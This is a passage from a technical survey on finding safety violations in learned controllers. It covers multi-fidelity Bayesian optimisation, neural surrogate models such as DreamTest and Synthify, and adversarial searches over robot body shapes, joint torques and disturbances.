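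The function space for the kernel above contains only extremely smooth functions, so the theorem does not apply to a safety margin that jumps, whatever the value of B. The theorem also requires noise that averages zero and rarely produces extreme errors. The lower layer of a two-layer search breaks the zero-average condition, because its errors always make the controller look safer.

Finally, the program has to find the lowest bound over the whole range, which is itself a difficult optimisation problem. Ghosh and colleagues suggest starting a local search from many random points, but this can miss the lowest bound. They report violations in every controller experiment, and none ends with a verified controller.

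### Combining cheap and expensive simulators

Bayesian optimisation can also save time by running some tests in a faster, less accurate simulator. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2022), in *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, link the two simulators in one model:

ρ_full(x) = η ρ_cheap(x) + gap(x).

The constant η scales the low-fidelity simulator's robustness value, and a second Gaussian process models the remaining gap between that scaled value and the full simulator's. Suppose η is 0.8, the low-fidelity simulator gives 0.10, and the predicted gap is −0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The prediction for the full simulator is then 0.08 − 0.12 = −0.04, with the same standard deviation. The low-fidelity result alone suggests that the setting is safe, but the combined model predicts a violation, so the setting would be worth checking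 in the full simulator.

The program chooses the next setting and the simulator together. For each pair, it estimates how much the run would reduce the uncertainty about where the lowest value lies, and divides this by the computing time the run needs. If a run in the full simulator would remove 0.5 units of uncertainty and take 5 units of time, and a run in a faster simulator would remove 0.2 units and take 1, the program chooses the faster simulator because it removes 0.2 units of uncertainty per unit of time, compared with 0.1 for the full one.

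In 2022, the researchers assumed that a run on the full simulator took five times as much computing time as a run on a less accurate one. They made the less accurate simulator by either adding noise to the system's states or rounding them to two decimal places. Neither change would make a simulation five times as fast, so the experiments tested the selection method rather than real computing time. Compared with ordinary Bayesian optimisation, full-simulator runs in Cart-Pole fell by 20 per cent with the noisy version and 10 per cent with the rounded version. The corresponding reductions were 24 and 12 per cent in Mountain Car, and 23 and 20 per cent in Lunar Lander. At the assumed ratio of 5 to 1, moving 24 per cent of the runs to the less accurate simulator would reduce total computing time by about 19 per cent. In Lunar Lander, the search that combined both simulators also missed the most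 severe failures. Its lowest values averaged −0.36 and −0.49, compared with −0.55 for the full simulator alone.

*Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2024) replaced the hand-set costs with measured ones, added a third simulator of medium accuracy, and included three driving tasks. It multiplied the ratio of running times by the cosine similarity of the trajectories, so a fast simulator that behaves differently is given a higher cost. The table shows how much the cost per real violation fell compared with Bayesian optimisation on the full simulator.

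| Task | Cost of a full run relative to a cheap one | Saving with two simulators | Saving with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 20.8 | 32% | 50% |
| Lunar Lander | 4.5 | 65% | 69% |
| Highway driving | 14.5 | 26% | 18% |
| Merging | 2.6 | 58% | 3% |
| Roundabout | 27.2 | 70% | 61% |

The paper gives the two merging figures in the opposite order, probably by mistake. With three simulators, half of the merging runs used the full simulator, compared with 8 per cent with two. By the paper's cost ratios, the average run therefore took 83 per cent as much computation as a full run, compared with 44 per cent in the two-simulator search. The Cart-Pole figures may also be in the wrong order, because the paper says the three-simulator search there needed almost as much computation as using the full simulator.

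### When a cheap simulator misleads

In the highway task, false alarms cancelled much of the saving from using a simpler simulator alongside the full one. An average run took about 17 per cent as much computation as a full run, but the computation per real violation fell by only 26 per cent, so an average run must have found less than a quarter as many real violations. In four of the five tasks, Bayesian optimisation found more real violations in the same number of runs when it used only the full simulator. The exception was Lunar Lander, whose simpler simulators were closest to the full one.

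Shahrooei and colleagues checked the violations found in the simpler simulators and identified the false alarms. They do not say whether the computation they report includes these checks. The checks cannot reveal a failure that occurs only in the full simulator. In Lunar Lander, for example, a landing that fails only in wind can look safe in the simpler version, which has no wind. The gap term can correct this if the effect of the wind varies smoothly and the search has made enough full runs nearby. If the wind causes a failure only in a narrow region with no full runs, nothing in the model directs the search there.

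Some of the faster simulators would cause problems in a search for small deviations because they change parameters that the search would test. In Cart-Pole, the full simulator pushes the cart with a force of 20 and the faster one with 10, the same difference that made the controller fail in Zhang and colleagues' example. A faster simulator should keep the tested parameters at the same values and save time elsewhere, perhaps with larger time steps. The faster Cart-Pole runs were also only a third as long, so they could not show failures that occur later in a full-length run.

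### Choosing between Bayesian optimisation and an evolutionary search

The upper layer of Zhang and colleagues' search looks well suited to Bayesian optimisation, because it has few parameters and testing each deviation takes a lot of computation. A Gaussian process can also use every result immediately, whereas CMA-ES has to finish a batch before it adapts. But their published comparisons do not include Bayesian optimisation, so nobody can yet say how much closer to the original parameters its violations would be.

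The advantage shrinks as the number of parameters grows. If the robustness value stays similar over a fifth of each parameter's range, covering the space takes roughly 5² = 25 settings for two parameters, 3,125 for five and almost ten million for ten. The computation needed to fit an ordinary Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of results. In the braking-car experiment, a search over 100 unknowns still beat random sampling, but that system had a linear controller and violations were common enough for random sampling to find them.

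Abrupt drops like those in some of the heat maps are a more serious problem for the model. After the third result in the steering example, it predicts a value of 0.023 at a change of 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.008. If the margin in fact drops below zero at 0.42, the model gives almost no probability to a real failure. CMA-ES makes no such prediction, but it performs poorly on flat regions, where Bayesian optimisation can at least move to the settings where the model's predictions are most uncertain.

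Yancosek and Baheri (2024), in *BEACON*, compared Bayesian optimisation with CMA-ES on five systems. They measured the share of simulations that broke the requirement, limiting Bayesian optimisation to budgets of 100 to 500 runs and setting no limit for CMA-ES.

| System | Unknowns | Bayesian optimisation | CMA-ES | CMA-ES runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 4 | 52–81% | 87% | 4,788 |
| Automatic transmission | 4 | 53–86% | 84% | 4,744 |
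| Magnet with neural controller | 8 | 75–80% | 92% | 1,157 |
| F-16 collision avoidance | 5 | 77–81% | 54% | 6,442 |
| Engine fuel control | 11 | 15–16% | 17% | 14,363 |

These figures do not measure how quickly each method finds its first violation. When more than half of all runs fail, either method will probably find one within a few attempts, and CMA-ES did not need thousands of runs to find one. A search can also raise its share of violations by staying deep inside the unsafe region. With 11 unknowns, the methods were almost equal, perhaps because neither did much better than chance, but there is no random baseline to check this.

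Yancosek and Baheri also combined the two methods. Their program tests 20 settings, draws a box around the best five, and runs Bayesian optimisation inside it. After two boxes without improvement, it moves to an unexplored region. With 100 runs, the combined method raised the share of violations in Mountain Car from 52 to 75 per cent, but it made almost no difference in fuel control. They list discontinuous robustness values and large numbers of parameters as limitations.

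Bayesian optimisation isn't the leading method in conventional falsification, where the search is over input signals. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) compares its method with the entries in the 2025 edition of the yearly tool competition. Among these, FReaK, which learns a simplified model of the system, was best on 20 of 21 requirements, and the Bayesian entry was best on none.

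Their own method uses a language model to choose the next input based on the requirement, the signal names and the latest results. The method came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 cases. On six, its first simulation always broke the requirement. For example, full throttle, an easy guess, was enough to make a vehicle exceed a speed limit. Names such as "mass" and "friction" might likewise suggest which way to change a parameter, but they don't indicate how small a change is enough.

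### Looking for the nearest violation

Ghosh and colleagues minimise the robustness value, and their acquisition rule has no term for distance. In the steering example, this rule would choose 0.5 again after finding the violation there, because 0.5 still has the lowest bound. An engineer who wants the smallest change would test a value between 0.4 and 0.5.

The distance from the nominal parameters is known exactly, so only the robustness value needs a model. One suitable rule multiplies the probability of a violation at a setting by how much closer it is than the nearest violation so far. The model's three results give these scores:

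| Change in steering | Predicted value | Probability of a violation | Distance saved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.023 | 0.4% | 0.05 | 0.0002 |
| 0.46 | 0.007 | 18% | 0.04 | 0.007 |
| 0.47 | −0.008 | 86% | 0.03 | 0.026 |
| 0.48 | −0.022 | over 99% | 0.02 | 0.020 |

The rule chooses 0.47, accepting some risk that the result will be safe for the chance of finding a violation at a smaller change. Until the search has found its first violation, it can use the ordinary lower bound. The model also gives a tentative lower limit on the size of change that can cause a violation. Its lower bound first falls below zero at a change of about 0.454, so it predicts that smaller changes are safe. CMA-ES provides no such estimate, but this one is reliable only if the smoothness assumption holds.

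*Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) offers a related idea for CMA-ES. It combines falsification with a method that ranks candidates under multiple constraints, in order to find inputs that satisfy several conflicting requirements. The same approach could search for small deviations by using distance as the objective and a violation as the constraint, without adding the two quantities together.

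Another option is πBO, a version of Bayesian optimisation that multiplies the acquisition score by a prior guess about where the answer lies. The influence of this guess fades as results accumulate. When Shahrooei and colleagues used πBO as a baseline, they assumed that failures lie near the edges of the range and gave those settings more weight. A search for the nearest violation would instead need a prior with most of its weight around δ₀.

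More recent work still concentrates on finding any violation with fewer simulations. Ramezani and Åkesson (2025) propose two improvements to the basic method with this aim in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, and they too search over input signals. A useful next experiment would use the distance-based rule in the upper layer of Zhang and colleagues' search and compare it with CMA-ES on the same six systems, with the same lower layer and number of simulations (10,000).

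## Learned models that predict how a run will end

A Gaussian process usually predicts a single number for each setting and becomes slow to fit with thousands of results. Neural networks can learn from far more runs, and they can use what happened during a run as well as its outcome. Researchers have trained such networks as surrogates, which are fast learned models that replace the simulator during part of the search and can also replace the controller.

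| Surrogate | Input | Output | Training data | Place in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity network | A state on a simulated run, the time, and a desired shift in that state | The change in the starting state that would cause the shift | Simulated runs from different starts | Proposes the next start to simulate |
| Failure classifier | The settings of a run | An estimated probability of failure | Settings and outcomes from the controller's training log | Scores candidates before simulation |
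| World model | The settings of a run | A failure score based on a predicted run | Every step in the training log | Scores candidates before simulation |
| Proxy program | The system's state | An action | The controller's own outputs | Replaces the controller during simulation |

The experiments with these surrogates varied the starting state or the layout of the scene, such as the bends in a road, but not mass, friction, steering gain or any other parameter of the dynamics. Each surrogate would need changes before it could be used to find small parameter deviations that cause violations.

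### Aiming a run at an unsafe state

The sensitivity of a controlled system describes how far a run moves when its starting state moves. If ξ(x₀, t) is the state at time t of a run that starts at x₀, then the sensitivity to a shift v is

Φ(x₀, v, t) = ξ(x₀ + v, t) − ξ(x₀, t).

In *NeuralExplorer*, Goyal and Duggirala (2020) trained neural networks to predict sensitivity and inverse sensitivity. The inverse sensitivity is the change in the starting state that moves the state at time t by a chosen amount.

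Suppose the boundary is 1 metre from the centre of the avenue. A car starts 0.20 metres from the centre and is 0.90 metres from it after three seconds. In a second run, it starts at 0.25 and reaches 1.00. Moving the start by 0.05 moved the final position by 0.10, so moving the final position from 0.90 to 1.10 should require moving the start by about 0.10, from 0.20 to 0.30. The search simulates a run from 0.30. If that car reaches 1.06, it has crossed the boundary. If it stays inside the boundary, the search repeats the calculation from the new run.

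Goyal and Duggirala typically simulated 30 or 50 runs of each system. Every pair of runs gives training examples at every time step, and 50 runs make 1,225 pairs. To look for a violation, their program picks random states in the unsafe set and steers runs towards them.

The predictions of inverse sensitivity could be poor, with a mean relative error of 70 per cent for Mountain Car with a neural controller. But after five rounds of prediction and simulation, the distance to the target had fallen to between 3 and 12 per cent of its original value. Each simulation corrects the previous prediction, so a rough direction can be enough. In some examples, S-TaLiRo, a conventional falsification tool, found a violation sooner than this method did.

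Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022), in *NExG*, identified a problem close to the target. The required change becomes very small there, but the network's error does not shrink with it. Their new network learns only the direction of the change, from runs that start within 0.01 of each other. The program sets the length of each step separately, using a fraction s of the remaining distance, and simulates a new run after every p steps. They prove that, under certain conditions, the distance d_k to the target after k simulations satisfies

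d_k ≤ (1 − spγ)ᵏ d₀ + r/s.

Here r accounts for the part of the prediction error that does not shrink with the step. γ is 1 − eη₂/η₁, where e is the relative error and η₂ and η₁ are the most and the least that the system can stretch the gap between two runs. If e is 0.1, γ is 0.5 when η₂/η₁ is 5, but zero when the ratio is 10, and the guarantee no longer holds. The trained networks had mean relative errors of 4 to 17 per cent, but the theorem assumes a bound that holds everywhere, and a mean does not provide one.

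Goyal and colleagues compared NExG with NeuralExplorer on 20 systems with neural controllers, which were not necessarily trained by reinforcement learning. Depending on the system, NExG took an average of 4 to 17 simulations and reduced the distance to 0.3 to 3.9 per cent of its original value. NeuralExplorer took 10 to 30 simulations and reduced it to 4.3 to 22.5 per cent.

NExG also needed fewer simulations than S-TaLiRo to find violations. In one system with four state variables, S-TaLiRo used an average of 98 of its 100 permitted simulations, and its mean robustness value was still positive. NExG used six, and its mean was negative. These counts exclude the 440 runs used to train the network. NExG saved 92 simulations per search in this system, so it would take five searches to save more simulations than the training used. In an easier system, where S-TaLiRo needed 12 simulations and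 NExG three, it would take 49.

### Learning from the controller's training log

Training a controller already produces thousands of runs, so a surrogate trained on the log of those runs may need no new simulations. In *DREAMTEST*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit Uesato and colleagues (2018) with training a failure predictor on such a log and using it to decide which configurations to test first. A configuration is the list of numbers that sets up a run, such as a car's starting position and which parking spaces are occupied.

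INDAGO (Biagiola and Tonella, 2024) uses this idea to search for failures. It trains a small neural network on the configuration c and the outcome (pass or fail) of each training run. The network estimates the probability of failure at any c, and INDAGO looks for configurations with a high estimate. One version uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates recorded failures and keeps the variants with the highest estimates. The recommended version starts from a recorded failure and follows the network's gradient to increase the estimate. The surrogate makes this possible because a black-box simulator provides no gradient. INDAGO then runs each proposed configuration in the simulator to check whether the controller fails.

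However, the controller keeps changing during training, so an old result may not apply to the finished version. Xu and colleagues call such results "stale labels" and re-ran many of the recorded configurations with the final controllers for three tasks.

| Task | Configurations re-run | Failure became pass | Pass became failure | Failure rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 | 2.6% → 1.4% |
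| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 | 7.0% → 6.6% |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 | 11.5% → 12.8% |

In Parking, only 91 outcomes (2 per cent) changed, but failures were so rare that the 71 that changed from failure to pass make up about 60 per cent of the recorded failures. A search that starts from recorded failures would therefore often begin at a configuration the finished controller can handle.

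In Humanoid, nearly equal numbers of outcomes changed from failure to pass and from pass to failure, so improvement alone does not explain the changes. Later training may have made the controller worse in some situations, and chance within a run can also change its outcome. Re-running only the recorded failures, of which Parking's full log has 132, would take little computation and remove the outdated ones, but it would not find configurations that used to pass and now fail.

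### How DreamTest predicts a run

INDAGO's classifier uses only how each training run was set up and how it ended. DreamTest, the method that Xu and colleagues developed, also learns from the steps in between. It trains a world model, a network that predicts how a system changes from one step to the next and can therefore generate a run without the simulator. For a new configuration c, it works as follows:

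1. A network turns c into a memory vector h₀. The program then draws a second vector z₀ from a probability distribution that depends on h₀. Together the two vectors represent the start of the run.
2. The network predicts the controller's next action from these vectors, using an imitation it learned from the log instead of calling the real controller.
3. It updates the memory from the previous vectors, the predicted action and the configuration, and the program draws a new random vector. Supplying the configuration at every step keeps information about a distant bend available when the car reaches it.
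4. The network estimates the probability d̂ that the run ends at this step, and the probability ŷ that the ending is a failure.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the run has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

Xu and colleagues call the result an imagined rollout. The same configuration can produce different rollouts because of the random draws, so the program generates several and averages their scores.

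In training, the network also predicts the next observation and reward, and the program compares all its predictions with the log. The network can use the recorded observation at each step during training, but not when scoring a new configuration, which has no recorded observations. The training rule therefore penalises differences between the random vector's distribution given the observation and the distribution predicted without it.

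The score of one rollout is

s = Σₜ Sₜ₋₁ d̂ₜ ŷₜ,

where Sₜ₋₁ is the probability that the run is still going just before step t. Each failure prediction therefore counts in proportion to the probability that the run ends at that step. Consider a rollout that stops after three steps.

| Step | Probability still running | d̂ | Probability of ending here | ŷ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
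| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.114 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.2 | 0.114 |

At step 3, the formula gives an ending probability of 0.57 × 0.80 = 0.456. The remaining 0.114 is the probability that the run would continue, and the program adds it to the last step so that the probabilities sum to 1. The rollout scores 0.273. If a second rollout scores 0.427, the configuration's average score is 0.35.

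The failure prediction of 0.9 at step 1 has little effect because the run is unlikely to end there. This is sensible because the network learns to predict failure only from the final steps of recorded runs, and its predictions at other steps can be unreliable. When Xu and colleagues instead used the highest failure prediction in each rollout, the accuracy measure for Parking fell from 0.156 to 0.039.

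### Results on Parking, Humanoid and DonkeyCar

In Parking, a car must reach a target space without colliding, and 24 numbers describe the target space, the car's starting pose and the occupied spaces. In Humanoid, a simulated body must stay upright for 300 steps from a starting posture and motion described by 47 numbers. In DonkeyCar, a car steers by camera along a track built from twelve elements.

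Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged configurations that fail, and recall is the share of all failures that the model flags. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the failure rate. They also let each method propose 50 configurations, ran them in the simulator and counted the novel failures, those that did not match a failure in the training log. The accuracy figures below use the re-run outcomes, and the failure counts are for groups of ten models with averaged scores.

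| Task | Failure rate | Area: DreamTest | Area: best alternative | Novel failures: DreamTest | Novel failures: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 1.4% | 0.120 | 0.061 (+97%) | 14.5 | 11.2 (+29%) |
| Humanoid | 6.6% | 0.198 | 0.177 (+12%) | 21.5 | 17.6 (+22%) |
| DonkeyCar | 12.8% | 0.422 | 0.304 (+39%) | 12.2 | 6.8 (+79%) |

The percentages in brackets show DreamTest's advantage. The two Humanoid differences are not statistically significant over the ten repetitions, but the other four are. The 97 per cent gain in Parking starts from a very low base. An area of 0.120 is far better than chance but still far from reliable prediction.

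The counts of novel failures compare the best combination of surrogate and search algorithm on each side, and the best algorithm differed between tasks. DreamTest did best with the slope-following search in Parking and with simple ranking, which scores 3,000 candidates and simulates the top 50, in the other two tasks. A tester with a new system would not know in advance which algorithm to choose. When the surrogates all used ranking, DreamTest found the most novel failures in all three tasks, which is stronger evidence for the model itself.

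With the genetic algorithm, DreamTest did poorly in DonkeyCar. An average of 36.8 of its 50 proposals made the controller fail, but 33 of these were exact copies of recorded failures. Xu and colleagues suggest that DreamTest's accurate model kept the search in a small region of known crashes, while the errors of less accurate models helped their searches leave it.

Their definition of novelty is also loose, because a configuration counts as new if one number differs in the fourth decimal place. They therefore grouped the failed runs by behaviour, such as the car's path or the height of the falling body. DreamTest generally covered more groups, though the genetic algorithm in DonkeyCar was again the main exception.

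In DonkeyCar, random testing found fewer than one novel failure in 50 runs, although we would expect about six from the table's failure rate of 12.8 per cent. The random tracks were probably easier than those in the training log, so that rate is a poor guide to how many failures a random test should find.

Predicting the whole run helped most in tasks where the outcome depends on a long interaction. When Xu and colleagues kept the trained network but classified configurations without rollouts, the area in DonkeyCar fell from 0.393 to 0.177, measured with the original log labels. In Humanoid it only fell from 0.210 to 0.205, probably because the starting posture largely decides whether the body falls. A change in steering gain affects every action in a run, so predicting its effects is probably more like the DonkeyCar task.

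Training one DreamTest model took about 20 minutes for Parking or Humanoid and an hour for DonkeyCar. A group of ten models can then rank 3,000 configurations in about 30 seconds, while simulating them all at 20 seconds each would take almost 17 hours. For a fast simulator such as Cart-Pole, training the models could easily take longer than the simulations they replace.

### Replacing the controller with a short program

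Sometimes the controller itself takes most of the computing time. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, measured this in a simulated car with a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. The controller accounted for 79 per cent of the search time and the car's physics for 14 per cent. Their tool, Synthify, replaces the controller with a short program during the search. For this car, the program is a single formula:

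steering = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272,

where η is the angle between the car and the road, and d is its distance from the centre line.

Synthify finds the three coefficients by starting with random values and trying many small random changes to them. It adjusts the coefficients based on how each variant's outputs compare with the neural controller's. It then searches for violations using the formula and the simulated car. When it finds one, it repeats the run with the neural controller. If the violation disappears, Synthify makes one small round of adjustments to the formula and continues searching.

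Synthify also splits a requirement into parts, such as the limits on either side of the road, and searches for a violation of one part at a time. It usually picks the part at random, so an easily broken limit does not take up the whole search.

Shi and colleagues tested eight systems, with 50 searches for each. Synthify found a real violation in every search, while PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in 54.5 per cent. On the five systems where PSY-TaLiRo found any violations, it averaged 543 seconds for the 50 searches, compared with 97 for Synthify.

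Both tools had the same number of searches, so the shorter running time cannot explain the higher success rate. Without the proxy program, Synthify's success rate fell to 51.7 per cent. The proxy, a simple formula, may break the requirement more easily than the neural controller and so direct the search to difficult starting states, where the neural controller often fails too.

Violations that disappeared with the neural controller were rare, averaging 2.1 in 50 searches. The researchers attribute this to the close match between the two controllers' outputs, which differed by an average of 19 per cent of the output range. But their results for individual systems do not support this. The difference was 10 per cent in the quadcopter, which had 6.3 such violations, and 40 per cent in the oscillator, which had none. The average difference evidently matters less than whether the two controllers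 differ in dangerous situations.

### Adding physical parameters

An engineer could use a failure classifier or a world model for deviations by adding the parameters δ to the configuration. But if every training run used the same mass and steering gain, the training log contains no information about what happens when they change. A controller trained with randomised parameters has a suitable log, though only for the range used in training. For any other controller, the engineer would have to simulate runs under many deviations.

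One of Zhang and colleagues' two-layer searches already produces 10,000 runs, about as many as Xu and colleagues' logs contained. All of these runs come from the finished controller, so their labels are not stale. But they cover only 100 deviations, and a new log would cover the range of deviations better if each run used a different one.

The surrogate could then do much of the lower layer's work. The program would score each deviation with 1,000 starting states and keep the highest score, which would take about 10 seconds per deviation with ten DreamTest models. The models might imitate the controller less reliably here, because a car with different steering reaches states that are rare in the log. Xu and colleagues propose calling the real controller in future work. That would suit this search well, because a deviation leaves the controller unchanged.

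NExG's network would need too much retraining for a two-layer search. It describes the system at one parameter setting, and training a new network for each deviation would take 440 runs each time, while Zhang and colleagues' lower layer uses only 100. An engineer could instead treat the parameters as extra state variables that stay constant during a run, and train one network on pairs of runs that differ in both parameters and starting states.

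Such a network could also estimate the smallest change that causes a failure. Suppose a car passes 0.8 metres from the boundary, and the network predicts that its position at that moment shifts towards the boundary by 4 metres per unit of scaled steering change and 1 metre per unit of scaled speed change. If the effects are linear, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is 0.188 in steering and 0.047 in speed. Its size is 0.8 / √(4² + 1²) = 0.194, slightly less than the 0.2 needed with steering alone. The estimate would be wrong if the safety margin drops suddenly as the parameters change, but simulating the estimated change would be a good next test.

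Proxy programs are the easiest to extend because Synthify still simulates the machine, and the engineer can set the machine's parameters as usual. The program should imitate the controller in the states that a changed machine reaches, so the engineer would have to fit it to runs under several deviations. It would save little time in a task like CarRun, where the controller is a small network and takes less time to run than the simulation. A linear formula may also lack the irregularities that make a neural controller fail after a small parameter change, so the search could miss those failures.

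All four surrogates would also need a search that prefers small deviations. The rule for Gaussian processes multiplies the probability of a violation by the reduction in distance from δ₀. This does not suit DreamTest, which is trained on extra copies of failed runs, so its scores rank configurations but are not reliable probabilities. A simple alternative is to discard every deviation further from δ₀ than the nearest confirmed violation, then simulate the highest-scoring one that remains. To avoid very small improvements, the search could first try deviations at least 20 per cent closer to δ₀ than that violation.

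### Checking predicted failures in the simulator

A search for the worst predicted result also tends to find the surrogate's largest errors. Suppose a controller has a safety margin of 0.05 from every starting state under some deviation, and a surrogate predicts these margins with independent errors of standard deviation 0.03. Among 1,000 starting states, the lowest prediction will typically be about −0.05, so the surrogate would predict a violation even though every run is safe. This cannot happen if the lower layer uses the real simulator.

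The engineer therefore has to run each predicted failure once in the simulator, with the real controller, before counting it. Many predictions fail this test. Even in Humanoid, where DreamTest found the most novel failures, 57 per cent of its 50 proposals were safe or already in the log. Adding each result to the training data can also improve the surrogate. Synthify does this with false violations, and without these corrections its success rate fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent.

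As with simplified simulators, these checks cannot reveal failures that the surrogate wrongly scored as safe. An engineer can estimate how common these mistakes are by simulating a random sample of the low-scoring deviations near δ₀, with several starting states for each. If some fail, the surrogate needs more training data from that region.

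## Adversarial search over bodies, actuators and disturbances

The surrogate experiments changed starting states and scenes. Two studies of simulated walking robots are closer to the search for small parameter changes, because they change physical properties that stay fixed for a whole run. Both use adversarial search, which looks for the most harmful change within a set size limit. Other attacks change the disturbance at every step, and the failures they cause are harder to translate into parameter changes.

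### Changing a walking robot's body

Azakami, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial Body Shape Search for Legged Robots*, altered the length or thickness of robots' body parts until controllers that had learned to walk failed. They suggest that corrosion, dents or material stuck to the surface could cause such changes in a real robot. A part of length bᵢ is changed to length (1 + δᵢ)bᵢ, where δᵢ is between −ε and ε. They searched for the δ that gave the lowest reward, averaged over 50 simulated walks because the controllers choose their actions partly at random.

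The search method is differential evolution. Like CMA-ES, it needs only the scores of the candidates it tries, but it takes its steps from the differences between candidates and does not fit a Gaussian distribution. It starts with a random population and, in each generation, does the following for every member:

1. Pick two other members at random, subtract one from the other, multiply the difference by a factor F, and add the result to the best candidate so far. This gives a mutant.
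2. Build a trial candidate by taking each number from the mutant with a probability of about 0.7 and from the current member otherwise. At least one number must come from the mutant.
3. Simulate the trial. If its average reward is no higher than the current member's, it takes that member's place.

Suppose the search changes only the right and left thighs, each by at most 5 per cent. The best candidate is (+4, −3), the two random members are (+2, +1) and (−1, +2), and F is 0.6. The random members differ by (+3, −1), and adding F times this difference to the best candidate gives the mutant (+5.8, −3.6), which the limit reduces to (+5, −3.6). If the current member is (+1, −2) and only the first number comes from the mutant, the trial is (+5, −2). As the members become more alike, their differences shrink and the search takes smaller steps.

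Azakami and colleagues tested three robots with limits of 1, 5 and 10 per cent. The table gives the smallest of these limits at which the average reward clearly fell.

| Robot | Changes in length | Changes in thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d (two legs) | 5% | 5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 5% | no clear fall at 10% |
| Humanoid | 1% | 1% |

Length changes of up to 5 per cent cut Walker2d's reward by 82 per cent. The search made the robot's right thigh 4.8 per cent longer and its left thigh 4.7 per cent shorter, and the lopsided robot lost its balance and fell. A tester who always changed both legs by the same amount would miss this failure. The most harmful thickness changes made every part of Walker2d thicker and therefore heavier. In Humanoid, they enlarged the head and thinned most of the other parts, and the robot toppled backwards.

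These results don't identify the smallest harmful change, because the search looks for the most harmful change within a fixed limit. The limit also applies to each part separately, so changing seven parts by 5 per cent each counts as no larger than changing one by 5 per cent. For example, no single length in Walker2d changes by more than 4.8 per cent, but the Euclidean norm of the length changes is 10.2 per cent.

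An engineer could find the smallest harmful limit, ε, by bisection, because raising ε only adds candidates and so can never raise the lowest possible reward. For Walker2d, four more searches would narrow the gap between 1 and 5 per cent to a quarter of a percentage point. But each search would need at least 70,000 simulated runs (14 candidates in each of 100 generations, with 50 runs per candidate), seven times as many as one of Zhang and colleagues' two-layer searches.

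### Changing the strength of the joints

In the companion study *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) left the body unchanged and multiplied each joint's torque command by 1 + δᵢ for the whole run. This is the same kind of change as the speed and steering multipliers in CarRun, but with eight for Ant and 17 for Humanoid.

Random search, numerical gradient descent and differential evolution each had 1,250 minutes of computing time for Ant and 2,250 for Humanoid. Numerical gradient descent starts from no change, adjusts one joint at a time slightly to measure the effect on the average reward, and then adjusts all the joints together in the direction that lowers it. Each step for Ant requires nine averages of 100 walks each, or 900 simulations. Differential evolution found the most harmful changes for Ant and also converged fastest. For Humanoid, it did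 no better than random search.

The gradient method probably did poorly because it started near zero change. Ant's reward fell substantially only once the limit reached 30 per cent, so the slope near zero was small and the randomness in the walks could easily hide it. At a limit of 50 per cent, the worst change strengthened the joints of three legs by 33 to 49 per cent and barely changed the fourth leg. The extra force pushed Ant upwards and tended to make it fall.

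Humanoid's reward did not change noticeably even when its joint torques were perturbed by 50 per cent. Otomo and colleagues suggest that it learned not to fall because it fell often during training. The body-shape results count against this explanation, since Humanoid was the most fragile of the three robots in those tests and lost much of its reward at 1 per cent. The two studies trained their controllers separately and with slightly different rewards, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a controller can apparently tolerate large errors in one kind of parameter but be sensitive to very small errors in another, so testing only joint torques could miss a weakness.

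### Fixed and varying perturbations

A more powerful attacker can choose a new perturbation at every step. Let D be the set of permitted perturbations and T the number of steps. A fixed attacker picks one d from D and applies it throughout, while a varying attacker picks a sequence d₀, d₁, …, d_{T−1}. The constant sequence d, d, …, d is one of the varying attacker's options, so

min over sequences of ρ(d₀, …, d_{T−1}) ≤ min over d of ρ(d, …, d),

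where ρ is the STL robustness value of the run. The best varying attacker therefore does at least as much damage as the best fixed one. The same is true in a system with randomness, because an attacker that observes the state can ignore it and repeat the same perturbation. A trained attacker may still do worse than a constant change if its training went badly.

The reverse does not hold, as a two-step example with an imaginary car shows. The car starts at the centre (y = 0) and must stay within 0.5 metres of it. At each step, the controller overcorrects, moving the car by −1.5y from its sideways position y, and a crosswind pushes it by d, which is at most 0.4 metres in either direction. The next position is y − 1.5y + d = −0.5y + d.

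| Wind | Position after step 1 | Position after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 at both steps | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 at both steps | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| −0.4, then 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

No constant wind within the limit can push the car out, however long the run lasts, because the car's position never exceeds the size of the push. The changing wind pushes it out because the controller's overcorrection and the second gust act in the same direction. An engineer would be wrong to record this failure as a violating deviation, since no fixed wind setting in the permitted range causes it.

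In this example, a constant wind must exceed 0.5 metres per step to cause a violation, but a wind that changes direction can cause one in two steps at a little over 0.33. The smallest harmful varying perturbation is never larger than the smallest harmful fixed one. A search that finds a varying attack of size 0.35 shows only that the varying minimum is at most 0.35, which gives no bound on the fixed minimum. An engineer would need to prove that no varying attack below some size works, which would show that all fixed changes below that size are safe too.

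The varying attacker also has a much harder search problem, with 1,000 numbers to choose in a 500-step CarRun simulation instead of two.

### Attackers that learn during the search

Reinforcement learning suits this larger problem because the attacker can observe the system and adapt its next action. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained such an attacker against a simulated automatic transmission. At each step, it observes the vehicle and chooses the next throttle and brake settings, whereas conventional falsification tools choose the whole input signal before the run starts.

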